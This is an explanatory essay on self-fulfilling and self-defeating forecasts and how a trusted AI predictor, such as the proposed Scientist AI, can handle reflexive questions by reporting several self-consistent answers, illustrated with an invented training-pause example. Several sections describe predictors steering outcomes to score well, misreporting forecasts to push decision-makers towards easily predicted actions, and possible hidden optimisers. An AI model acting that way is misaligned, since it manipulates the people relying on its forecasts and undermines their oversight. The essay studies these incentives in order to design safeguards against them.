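# Answering questions whose forecast changes the outcome: reporting several self-consistent answers instead of refusing

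## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A forecast can help cause or prevent the event it describes. A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people believe it and act on it. In the usual example, a bank run, depositors hear that a sound bank will fail and withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail. The sociologist Robert Merton used this example in 1948 when he coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". A self-defeating forecast turns out false for a similar reason. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses the standard case, in which an agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. So many growers believe him and use their land for something else that the glut never arrives, and the price may even rise a little.

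In both stories, the forecast affects the event through people. Someone has to hear it, believe it and act differently as a result, and their actions have to affect the event. A rain forecast changes who carries an umbrella but not whether it rains. Harel emphasizes belief rather than publication, because a forecast changes nothing if nobody believes it, even if everyone has read it. The event need not be social. In one of Harel's examples, a physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days, which is correct given the technology of the day. An engineer who believes the prediction then invents a way to stop the asteroid.

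A question is reflexive when its true answer depends on the answer someone gives. For example, "How large will next year's wheat crop be?" is reflexive if growers hear the forecast and change how much they plant. A question about the size of last year's crop isn't reflexive, because that crop has already been harvested.

### The dispute over public prediction

The wheat economist's problem looks general. Suppose he anticipates the growers' reaction and corrects his forecast for it. The growers will then react to the corrected forecast, so he has to correct it again, and the corrections may never end. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this doubt to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can negate itself.

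The philosopher of science Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king who fulfilled an oracle's prophecy by trying to escape it. He used the term in his attack on the belief in laws of historical destiny, which he published as articles in 1944 and as a book in 1957. The effect was also hard to reconcile with his own view that the natural and social sciences share one method, and *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never removed the inconsistency.

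Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in work on election forecasts the same year, gave a mathematical reply. They assumed that the forecaster can predict the event correctly if he keeps the prediction to himself, and that he knows how people would react to any number he might announce. They proved that at least one number would come exactly true if announced, given what Harel states as three conditions: the quantity has a finite lower and upper bound, the reaction has a definite value for every possible announcement, and the reaction varies continuously, so that a slightly different announcement produces only a slightly different result.

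### Why a continuous curve meets the diagonal

A self-consistent forecast, or fixed point, is an announced probability that remains correct after people react to it. For a single event, a graph shows where these forecasts lie. The horizontal axis is p, the probability that the forecaster announces, and the vertical axis is g(p), the probability that the event would have once people had reacted. Both run from 0 to 1. The function g is called the reaction curve. The self-consistent forecasts are the points where this curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, because g(p) = p there.

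If the forecaster announces 0, the event's probability g(0) cannot be lower than that, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. If he announces 1, the probability g(1) cannot be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If g is continuous, the curve must therefore meet the diagonal at some p, where g(p) = p. This follows from applying the intermediate value theorem to g(p) − p. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which is more general and also covers forecasts of many quantities at once.

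So the economist doesn't have to keep revising his forecast forever. If he announces a mild fall in the price, the growers cut back a little, and for some size of announced fall, the cutback leaves the price where he forecast it.

Critics have mostly left the proof alone and gone for its conditions. One objection that Harel reports concerns elections: in a town of ten voters a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so neither the share nor the reaction to a forecast of it can be continuous. That seems harmless for the probability of an event, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 even though the event either happens or does not. Two other objections carry over better. Readers round, and treat 42.9% and 43% as the same number. They also respond to thresholds, much as shoppers who would pay $39.99 balk at $40. Suppose a regulator ignores any forecast of an accident below 0.5, in which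 case the accident has a probability of 0.7, and steps in at 0.5 or above, which cuts the probability to 0.3. Then no single number is correct once announced, because the curve jumps down over the diagonal without touching it. (An upward jump does no such damage. A reaction curve that never falls meets the diagonal somewhere even if it has gaps.)

Harel's asteroid is a harder case because nobody could have listed the engineer's invention among the possible reactions beforehand, so the forecaster cannot draw a curve. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found another limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In this model, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

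Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster needs the entire model of how people act, including how far they will believe him, since the correct number for a half-believed forecast differs from the correct number for a fully believed one. Proving that a correct number exists does not reveal what it is. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can partly make up for not having this model by learning from experience. By publishing many forecasts, watching the outcomes and allowing some randomness in what he announces, he can efficiently learn to make forecasts that match outcomes on average, even where people's reaction changes abruptly as the forecast changes. This suits forecasts about patients or pupils, who come in large numbers, but is much less help with a question that comes up once. Forecasts that match outcomes on average can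 also still be poor, and Perdomo constructs a case in which they explain none of the variation in what happens.

The 1954 result also leaves open how many correct forecasts there are, which matters more than the gaps in the curve. Palacio-Vera's model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If most people are like them, a higher forecast produces a lower result, so the reaction curve slopes down and, if it is continuous, crosses the diagonal exactly once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Their curve slopes up and can cross the diagonal several times, so "the bank will probably survive" and "the bank will probably fail" may each be a correct forecast if someone announces it.

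### When a trusted AI gives the answer

Questions about AI progress and AI policy are often of this second, awkward sort when the forecaster is an AI system that many people trust. If an obscure commentator predicts that some capability will arrive within two years, hardly anyone changes plans, so the reaction curve is close to flat. If a system with a strong record predicts the same, investors may fund the work, rival labs may hurry and governments may start drafting rules, all of which affect the arrival date. In policy the actors are few, they read the same forecasts, and each one's best move depends on what it expects the others to do, which makes many of them trackers.

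In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) describes a founder who asks an AI oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect both their funding and the effort put into the company. If the oracle announces a probability of 0.1, the true probability becomes 0.1, and the same holds for 0.9. An answer of 0.8 is also self-consistent, though precariously. If her company builds AI and success means reaching some new capability, this is a question about AI progress.

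All three numbers are accurate, so the oracle cannot settle the founder's question by being more accurate. Whatever determines which of several admissible answers the system reports is its selection rule. Heitzig worries that a capable system could in principle bend this rule towards outcomes that suit it, but does not object to the answer influencing the founder, who asked because she wanted to be influenced by it.

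That worry applies to a design called the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed as an alternative to AI agents. It would explain the world and estimate how likely things are, without goals about how they turn out. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, already noted that such a system could still influence events, for example if its election forecast swayed the election. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later described the design as two parts, a Predictor and a Scaffold. The Predictor is a trained model that takes a question and returns a probability. It is trained to fit a fixed body of data and is never rewarded for what happens after somebody uses an answer, which is meant to keep it from learning to steer outcomes. The Scaffold is the code around the Predictor, and it decides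 whether to release each answer. It can first have the Predictor estimate the harm that releasing the answer would do, then withhold the answer if the odds of harm are too far above what they would be with no answer.

A reflexive question complicates the handoff from the Predictor to the Scaffold. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest that training should only pose questions of the form "what would the probability of this event be if you were to answer q?", for different values of q. The answers trace out the reaction curve, although the paper calls getting accurate answers an open problem. The curve must then be turned into a forecast that an adviser can read. If it meets the diagonal in three places, the Scaffold must release one number, all three, or none, even if the Predictor's answers are perfect.

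### The training-pause example

Suppose several AI labs have voluntarily promised to pause training of their largest models. An adviser asks a widely trusted AI system how likely it is that at least one lab breaks the pause within a year, and the labs will see the system's answer. The case and all its numbers are invented, but anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

The labs here are trackers. Each would sooner keep the pause if the others keep it, and none wants to be the last to resume. A high announced probability therefore makes a breach more likely, and a low one makes it less likely. The reaction curve has three straight pieces:

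- g(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p, for p from 0 to 0.4
- g(p) = 2p − 0.5, for p from 0.4 to 0.6
- g(p) = 0.40 + 0.5p, for p from 0.6 to 1

When the announced risk is below 0.4 or above 0.6, each additional percentage point in the announcement adds half a point to the actual risk. Between 0.4 and 0.6, it adds two points, because in that range the labs are deciding whether to prepare for a restart. No announcement makes the outcome certain. If the system announced 0, a risk of 0.10 would remain, and if it announced 1, the pause would still have a 0.10 chance of holding.

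The pieces join up. At p = 0.4 the first two both give 0.30, and at p = 0.6 the last two both give 0.70. The curve is therefore continuous and must meet the diagonal at least once. To find where the first piece does so, set g(p) equal to p:

p = 0.10 + 0.5p, so 0.5p = 0.10, so p = 0.2.

This lies between 0 and 0.4, where the formula applies. Checking it directly, an announcement of 0.2 produces a risk of 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, as announced. The same steps on the other two pieces give 0.5 and 0.8, so the self-consistent forecasts are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. (The middle one is unstable, in that small errors around it grow when the forecaster keeps revising, whereas errors around the other two shrink.)

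| Probability announced | Probability that a lab then breaks the pause |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 0.275 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

The withheld forecast is the probability of a breach if the system works out an answer and nobody sees it. Here it is 0.35. This is the private prediction that the economists of 1954 took for granted, and it is correct as long as it stays private. Once the system announces it, the labs take some comfort from it and the risk drops to 0.275, so an honest report of the private number would be wrong by 7.5 percentage points.

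The no-answer baseline is the probability of a breach if the system openly declines to answer. Here it is 0.45, ten points higher than the withheld forecast, because the labs can see that somebody asked and got no reply, and some of them suspect bad news. Like the withheld forecast, it would be wrong if published, because announcing 0.45 would produce a risk of 0.40. Refusing spares the system from choosing between 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but in this example it makes the pause more likely to fail than keeping the answer secret would.

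## Deciding whether to refuse

There is still a good case for refusing. If a system picked one of the three self-consistent forecasts, it would help decide how likely the pause is to hold, and the adviser's question gives no basis for choosing among them.

Refusals are also easy to audit. If the rule is "no forecasts about whether labs will keep the pause", an auditor can check the log for violations. To audit a system that announced 0.2, the auditor would have to reconstruct the reaction curve, confirm that it meets the diagonal at 0.2, and find out why the system chose 0.2 over 0.5 and 0.8. Bengio and colleagues require every choice the Scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria, and a ban on a topic is a very explicit criterion.

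For some questions, any answer does harm. Suppose a journalist asks which of five shaky banks will fail first. Depositors will rush to withdraw their money from whichever bank a trusted system names, so it is better for the system not to name one.

Bans on topics tend to be broad, though. For a public version of the Scientist AI, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system estimate the harm from answering each question and filter out the dangerous ones. They would also block questions about the behavior of agents, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. Taken literally, this would exclude the adviser's question about the labs and most other reflexive questions, since these nearly always depend on what people will do. But the chemist example suggests that this rule is meant only to stop users from extracting dangerous know-how by asking what an expert would do.

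### What a refusal does

People also react to refusals. Heitzig's reaction function gives a probability for every answer the oracle could return, including an empty answer, which he interprets as declining to answer. On this view, the system can't avoid the problem by refusing, because that only replaces the consequences of giving a number with the consequences of a refusal.

In the training-pause example, the risk of a breach is 0.45 after an open refusal, compared with 0.35 if nobody had asked. How much the labs infer from the refusal depends on when they think the system refuses. Suppose they think the system's private number is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. If they believe it refuses nine times in ten when the number is alarming and three times in ten when it is reassuring, a refusal should make them 75% confident that the number is alarming, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.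 If they know it refuses every question about the pause, they stay at 50%.

If a system is going to refuse, it does better to decide from the question alone, before it works out an answer. This means it also withholds reassuring answers. Even then, the risk may not return fully to 0.35, because the labs still learn that somebody thought the pause was worth asking about.

A badly worded refusal can reveal the number. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a test in which language models were given a protected value and then received adversarial requests. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 trials, and in 27 of those the model quoted it while refusing the request. Three of the nine configurations never leaked the value, so these leaks are avoidable. One way to prevent them is to have simple code issue a fixed refusal, so that no model that has seen the number writes the message.

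The adviser has learned nothing and still has to decide whether to prepare for a breach. She doesn't know that the risk could settle at 0.2 or 0.8, depending on what the labs come to expect. That may be the most useful thing the system could have told her, because it suggests that a joint public commitment from the labs would be worth arranging.

She may also ask another forecaster. One that never considers how the labs will react might publish 0.7, and if the labs trust it as much as they trust the careful system, the risk becomes 0.75. A forecaster with a weaker reputation would influence the labs less, but each refusal by the careful system makes the careless one more attractive. The estimate of the no-answer baseline therefore has to include the possibility that she gets an answer elsewhere.

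### The log-odds release rule

A system that doesn't refuse whole topics has to decide case by case whether to refuse, and Bengio and colleagues give an exact rule for this, stated in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they are zero at a probability of 0.5, negative below it and positive above it.

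For a single question the rule runs as follows:

1. The designers name a harmful event H in advance and set a threshold, α.
2. The Scaffold takes a candidate answer q that is at least roughly self-consistent.
3. The Predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases q and treats every other question as it otherwise would.
4. The Predictor estimates the probability of H if the system returns "noprediction" instead.
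5. The Scaffold converts both probabilities to log-odds and subtracts the figure for "noprediction" from the figure for q. If the increase is α or more, it returns "noprediction". Otherwise it releases q.

Using log-odds makes the rule strict about rare disasters. An answer that raises the probability of H from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.69 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.501, the same absolute increase, adds only 0.004.

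To see the rule at work, let H be a breach of the training pause and set α at 0.5, so that the system withholds any answer that would multiply the odds of a breach by about 1.65 or more. An open refusal leads to a risk of 0.45. The odds are then 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, and the log-odds are −0.20. Announcing 0.8 leads to a risk of 0.8, with odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39. The increase is 1.39 − (−0.20) = 1.59, which is far over the threshold, so the system refuses. The other two candidates pass:

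| Candidate answer | Risk of a breach if released | Log-odds | Change from an open refusal | Decision at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −1.39 | −1.19 | release |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | +0.20 | release |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.39 | +1.59 | refuse |

The rule tests one candidate at a time, so it cannot choose between 0.2 and 0.5. A Scaffold could then pick the one with the lower predicted harm, but it would be steering the outcome, even if only towards safety.

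The Scaffold has to compare answering with an open refusal, not with silence that nobody notices. If it mistakenly used the withheld forecast of 0.35, whose log-odds are −0.62, announcing 0.5 would appear to add 0.62 to the log-odds, and the system would refuse. It would give up a usable answer to avoid an apparent 15-point rise in risk, when answering and refusing actually differ by 5 points.

The rule's main limit, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, is that it counts only the harm an answer adds to whatever would follow a refusal. It therefore assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option and that a refusal leads to inaction by default. They write that the threshold needs a separate analysis when refusing carries its own risk.

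The rule can release a dangerous answer when refusing is nearly as dangerous. Suppose the labs reacted to a refusal in a way that raised the risk to 0.75, with log-odds of 1.10. Announcing 0.8 would then add only 0.29 to the log-odds, so the rule would release that answer, the most dangerous of the three. The rule also doesn't count harm that an answer prevents. With the original baseline of 0.45, announcing 0.2 cuts the risk by 25 percentage points, but the rule treats it the same as an answer that changes nothing.

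Small increases can add up. If ten answers each add 0.4 to the log-odds of some harm, each would be allowed under a threshold of 0.5. If the effects add, the total of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, and a harm that began with a probability of 1% ends up at about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also need the whole series of answers to stay within a separate limit, and they suggest dividing a risk budget among the released answers. A system that takes questions about the same pause every week would need a similar limit.

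All of this depends on the harm estimates, which may be poor for a one-off question about how rival labs will behave. LawZero, the nonprofit building the Scientist AI, summarizes the safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which states that the case does not cover one-off honest mistakes. Misjudging how the labs would interpret a refusal would be such a mistake.

Heitzig proposes giving the guardrail a range of harm probabilities instead of a single estimate, and emphasizing the upper end, so that it can release the answer, refuse or defer. Suppose the risk after an answer is between 0.46 and 0.65, and the increase over an open refusal is therefore between 0.04 and 0.82. The Scaffold should then refer the question to a person, because the threshold of 0.5 falls within the range of possible increases.

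### A sorting procedure

Most reflexive questions don't call for refusal, and the shape of the reaction curve goes a long way towards showing what they do call for. Once the forecaster has at least a rough estimate of the curve, it can work through these steps:

1. If the curve is flat, announce one number. Heitzig proves that his set-valued answer shrinks to a single ordinary probability when nothing the oracle returns, a refusal included, makes any difference to the event. In practice, the curve only has to be flat to within the forecaster's own error. If the risk would lie between 0.34 and 0.36 whatever the system announced, 0.35 will do.

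2. If there is one fixed point, announce it and mention the effect. Suppose a regulator warns the labs more sternly the higher the forecast, so that g(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Setting g(p) equal to p gives 1.5p = 0.6, so p = 0.4, and the system can report "40%, allowing for the warnings that this forecast is likely to prompt". Without the note, a reader might suppose that the forecaster had forgotten the regulator, and adjust for the warnings a second time.

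3. If there is no fixed point, forecast the event separately for each thing the readers might do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylized Covid example. Policymakers impose social distancing only if the announced probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, any other forecast leads to many, and no single number is right. But "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right, and it remains right after the policymakers read it and choose distancing. The same approach works for the regulator who ignores any accident forecast below 0.5: the risk is 0.7 if the regulator stays out and 0.3 if it steps in. This only works if the forecast affects the event through the named action and in no other way. Bengio and colleagues would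 allow the Scaffold to announce the number that misses by least, which for this regulator is 0.5, and it misses by 20 points.

4. If there are several fixed points, show more than one number. The system can list the self-consistent forecasts, give a range, or give separate forecasts for an answer that it publishes, one that it withholds and one that everybody ignores. The training pause belongs here.

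5. Before releasing any of these, check the harm. The log-odds comparison works for a list or a range as well as for a single number, provided that the Predictor estimates how people would react to the whole report. If the predicted increase in harm is unacceptable, refuse, but first look at the absolute risk after an open refusal, because the rule takes for granted that refusing is safe. Where any answer at all would do harm, as with the five banks, the system can skip the earlier steps and refuse on sight of the question, in the same words every time.

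## Estimating what would happen after each possible answer

Every alternative to refusing requires the forecaster to estimate the reaction curve. The Predictor can supply it one point at a time by answering the "if you were to answer q" questions that Fornasiere and colleagues suggest. Each question begins "I know you may give a different answer".

For the training pause, suppose the Scaffold asks about outputs of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A perfect Predictor would return 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. The output equals the resulting risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Asking about only 0, 0.5 and 1 would not have been enough. The risks at those outputs are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, which lie on a straight line, so a Scaffold that drew a line through them would find only the fixed point at 0.5.

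The query's odd opening words separate estimating an answer's effects from choosing the answer. A predictor that ignores its own influence will make systematic errors, but one that accounts for its influence while choosing what to say may come to choose self-fulfilling answers. With this query, the Predictor only has to estimate what would follow from an output that somebody else has picked.

### Why the output has to be an intervention

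In causal models, an intervention sets a variable directly and overrides whatever would normally determine it. Learning a variable's value as evidence, by contrast, also tells you something about its causes. The forecast for the same output can therefore be very different depending on whether the output is treated as an intervention or as evidence.

Suppose for a moment that the labs will never see the answer, so it can't affect them. On the public evidence, there is an even chance that one lab has already reserved computing power for a new training run. The risk of a breach is 0.6 if it has and 0.1 if it hasn't, which averages to 0.35, the withheld forecast. Suppose also that the system sometimes sees the reservation records and then announces 0.6 or 0.1 accordingly.

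A Predictor that treats the system's output as evidence will estimate the probability of a breach as 0.6 if the output is 0.6, because it infers that the system has seen a reservation. If the output is 0.1, it will return 0.1. A Predictor that treats the output as an intervention will return 0.35 in both cases, because a number typed in by hand is not evidence about the reservation. The second Predictor is right, since no forecast can influence whether a breach happens and the true curve is therefore flat. The first Predictor's curve meets the diagonal at 0.1 and 0.6, so the Scaffold would wrongly report two self-fulfilling forecasts.

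When the labs read the answer, they will treat it as evidence, because they think the system knows something. The curve should include the effect of that inference, but the Predictor must not draw the same inference from a number it was only asked to suppose.

Bengio and colleagues make this a requirement. Supposing a different output may change the Predictor's estimates of future events, but never its estimates of past ones. The reservation is in the past, so its probability must stay at one half whatever q is. To teach the Predictor this distinction, they suggest generating practice questions from small causal models. They also suggest setting up toy situations in which a forecast actually affects its own outcome, and adding the results to the training data.

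### Keeping outcomes from rewarding answers

A Predictor also has to learn how people react to forecasts without being trained to favor some reactions over others. Training may simulate a chain of events in which the system releases an answer, the labs read it and the pause holds or fails. Bengio and colleagues allow this, but they block the learning signal at the released answer, so that later events can't adjust the Predictor through the answer it released. The Predictor can learn that announcing 0.8 would lead labs to restart, but training neither rewards nor penalizes it for announcing 0.8.

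Real outcomes are treated similarly. If the system announces 0.2 and a lab then breaks the pause, the developers can't add that fact to the fixed data of the current training run. They can add it only to a larger dataset for a later run, as an ordinary record of something that happened. They may not use it to adjust the current Predictor or choose among its saved versions. Many language-model systems have no such barrier. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that when a system influences which prompts and responses its developers generate and keep, it helps produce its own supervision.

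Blocking the signal in training may not be enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways a predictor could start steering outcomes even though nobody trained it to. One is economic competition. If customers drop systems whose forecasts fail, the remaining systems may include some that made their forecasts come true. Another is that a predictor trained only on historical data might behave differently once its answers can affect events. Bengio and colleagues reply that serious steering would take many coordinated errors, and that training wouldn't favor those errors if it doesn't reward consequences. They argue only that such steering is unlikely, and concede that a hidden optimizer inside the network remains possible in principle.

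### The missing outcomes

Even with the learning signal properly blocked, each question provides data about only one answer, the one the system announces. If it announces 0.2 and the pause holds for a year, nobody finds out what would have happened after 0.5 or 0.8.

One outcome is weak evidence of how likely a breach is, even for the announced answer of 0.2. If the system announced 0.2 in each of 64 identical pauses, the share of breaches would still have a standard error of 5 percentage points.

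*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* considers a set of forecasts, one for each action that people might take. The paper calls the set observationally correct if it is right about the actions that could actually follow the forecast, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that could not. In the paper's example, a forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam on Route A, so all the drivers take Route B, which is easier to predict. The forecaster does well on Route B, and the forecast for Route A is never tested because nobody drives there. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent track record even when most of the curve is untested.

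More experience doesn't help much if the system keeps giving the same kind of answer. A system that always announces 0.2 will learn more and more about the curve at 0.2, and nothing about the steep stretch between 0.4 and 0.6. It has to extrapolate there from other cases, such as how the same labs reacted to forecasts of regulation, or how firms in other industries behaved when a voluntary agreement looked shaky. Bengio and colleagues require forecasts of the future to reuse causal mechanisms that past data already constrain, which is sensible, but it only helps if the past contains something sufficiently like a training pause. (Withholding some answers at random would supply a few of the missing cases.)

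How much does an error in the extrapolated part matter? In the middle segment of the training-pause curve, g(p) = 2p − 0.5. If the Predictor's estimate is 0.05 too high there, the Scaffold will solve

p = 2p − 0.45, so p = 0.45.

The fixed point has moved from 0.5 to 0.45. If the estimate is instead 0.05 too low, the fixed point moves to 0.55. Overestimating the risk therefore makes the system announce a lower number. Because the labs react strongly in this range, the true risk then falls to 2 × 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.40, so a 5-point error in the curve has lowered the real chance of a breach by 10 points.

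In general, an error of e moves the fixed point by e/(1 − s), where s is the slope of the curve. The outer segments have a slope of 0.5, so there the same error moves the fixed point twice as far as in the middle:

| Segment | Slope | True fixed point | Fixed point if the estimate is 0.05 too high | Risk after announcing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
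| 0.6 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In each row, the announced forecast misses by 5 points, the same as the error in the estimated curve, but it can lie much farther from the true self-consistent forecast. This distance is greatest when the curve runs nearly parallel to the diagonal. With a slope of 0.9, an error of 0.05 moves the fixed point by 0.5, so a forecaster who knows the curve to within 5 points knows almost nothing about where the self-consistent forecast lies. Errors can also remove fixed points. If the estimate for the training pause were more than 0.10 too high all along the curve, it would never dip below the diagonal in the lower half, and the fixed points at 0.2 and 0.5 would both disappear.

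### What goes wrong when accuracy is the reward

Rewarding the system for the accuracy of its released answers, without estimating the curve, works well for ordinary questions, where the answer doesn't affect the outcome. Forecasting tournaments use proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, for example, penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the risk is 0.2 regardless of the forecast, the expected penalty is 0.16 for announcing 0.2 and 0.20 for announcing 0.

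In the training-pause example the risk depends on the announcement, and the penalties come out differently:

| Probability announced | Actual risk | Error | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | none | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | none | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | none | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The three honest answers all score worse than 0 and 1, even though 0 and 1 are each wrong by 10 percentage points. This is because announcing 0 or 1 pushes the labs towards a more predictable outcome, which lowers the expected penalty. Since 0 and 1 score equally, the system would also have no reason to prefer a pause that will probably hold to one that will probably collapse. If announcing 1 led to a risk of 0.91 instead of 0.90, its penalty would drop to 0.09, and the best-scoring forecast would be that a breach is certain.

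Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that this is the usual situation. For the Brier score the reason takes one line. The expected penalty is p² + g(p)(1 − 2p), and at its minimum, if that lies strictly between 0 and 1,

p − g(p) = s × (p − 0.5),

where s is again the slope of the curve at p. The left side is the error. It is zero only if the curve is flat at that point or the announcement happens to be 0.5. Their theorems extend this well beyond the Brier score:

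- For every strictly proper scoring rule, and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction curve with that one fixed point on which some other forecast scores better. This holds even when people react so weakly that a one-point change in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than a point.
- If the reaction curve comes at random from a suitably smooth distribution, and the scoring rule is smooth too, then the best-scoring forecast, unless it lies at an extreme, is almost never self-consistent.
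- The possible error grows with the slope, and the possible distance from the fixed point grows faster, because it also contains the factor 1/(1 − s). Under the Brier score, a slope of 0.5 allows a forecast to be up to 25 points wrong and up to 50 points away from the fixed point.

For yes-or-no questions, designers who know a cap on the slope can build a scoring rule that brings the error as close to zero as they like. But the rule has to make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for precision near two-thirds and a few cents near one half. The rule also doesn't stop the system from steering when there are several fixed points, since the system still scores best at either the highest or the lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee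 arbitrarily small errors for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

They also ran simulations with the Brier score. With two outcomes and linear reaction curves, the worst cases reached the theoretical limits for slopes up to 0.5. With five outcomes, they drew 1,000 random linear reactions and got results for 948. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 away from the probabilities it produced and 0.152 away from the fixed point. (These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities, with a maximum of about 1.41.) A quarter of the forecasts were off by more than 0.138. These errors are too large to dismiss, although the models are toy models and nobody knows how steep real reaction curves are.

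Their bank-run example gives a worse result than the training pause. A newspaper's AI forecasts a run, readers react, and the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Along their curve, announcing 1 has the lowest Brier penalty, 0.054, and makes the run 94.6% likely. The honest answer of 0.1 makes a run far less likely but has a higher penalty, 0.09.

The same authors found training methods that avoid the problem. Each method holds fixed the probabilities that the last forecast produced while the system adjusts its next forecast to match them. As with blocking the signal at the released answer, the system gets no credit for changing the outcome, so it has no incentive to steer it. Under suitable conditions, repeating this process leads to a fixed point. Which one it reaches depends on arbitrary factors such as where training started, so the system may still end up at 0.8.

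Designers could instead correct the score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes subtracting an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was, so that a forecaster gains nothing by making the world easier to predict. The estimate needs at least two outcomes for each action that people take, but a question that comes up once, like the training pause, has only one.

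### Making two predictors compete

Making a separate forecast for each action readers might take can remove the self-reference, as with the accident forecasts for a regulator who stays out or steps in. Scoring these forecasts for accuracy brings back the incentive to steer the outcome. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single number, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which is as close to 90% as the predictor can get without triggering the extra care. That forecast also causes the most deaths, because these patients don't get the care.

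Suppose the unit instead asks for two risk estimates, one with extra care and one without. The predictor can report 90% without extra care and something higher with it. Extra care looks harmful, so the unit withholds it. The predictor gets a good score, because a 90% risk is easier to predict than a 20% one, and no patient receives the care that would expose the false estimate. The Route A traffic forecast had the same problem. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent such misreporting if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

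Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. These adjusted scores always add up to zero. If one predictor steers the decision towards something easy to predict, the others' unadjusted scores rise as much as its own, so the gain cancels.

In an example from the paper, action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker wants success. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a lone predictor tells the truth, the decision-maker chooses A, and its expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives A a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker chooses B, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56.

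If there is also an honest rival, and the decision-maker goes by the most favorable forecast for each action, the rival's 50% forecast keeps A the top choice. The liar is then scored on its 20% forecast for an action that succeeds half the time, so its raw score is −0.92 against the rival's −0.69. Subtracting the rival's score leaves the liar with −0.22, so it no longer benefits from lying. If both had lied, either could have gained 0.22 by switching to the truth.

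Hudson proves that with this decision rule, in equilibrium, the decision-maker always chooses the best action and every predictor is honest about that action. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this regardless of the decision-maker's preferences. The basic proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities.

His experiments used a simulated decision-maker with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network supplied the true probabilities. During training, he deliberately rewarded the predictors for influencing the choice. Without the zero-sum correction, they became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's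 results stopped improving at about that point. With the correction, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

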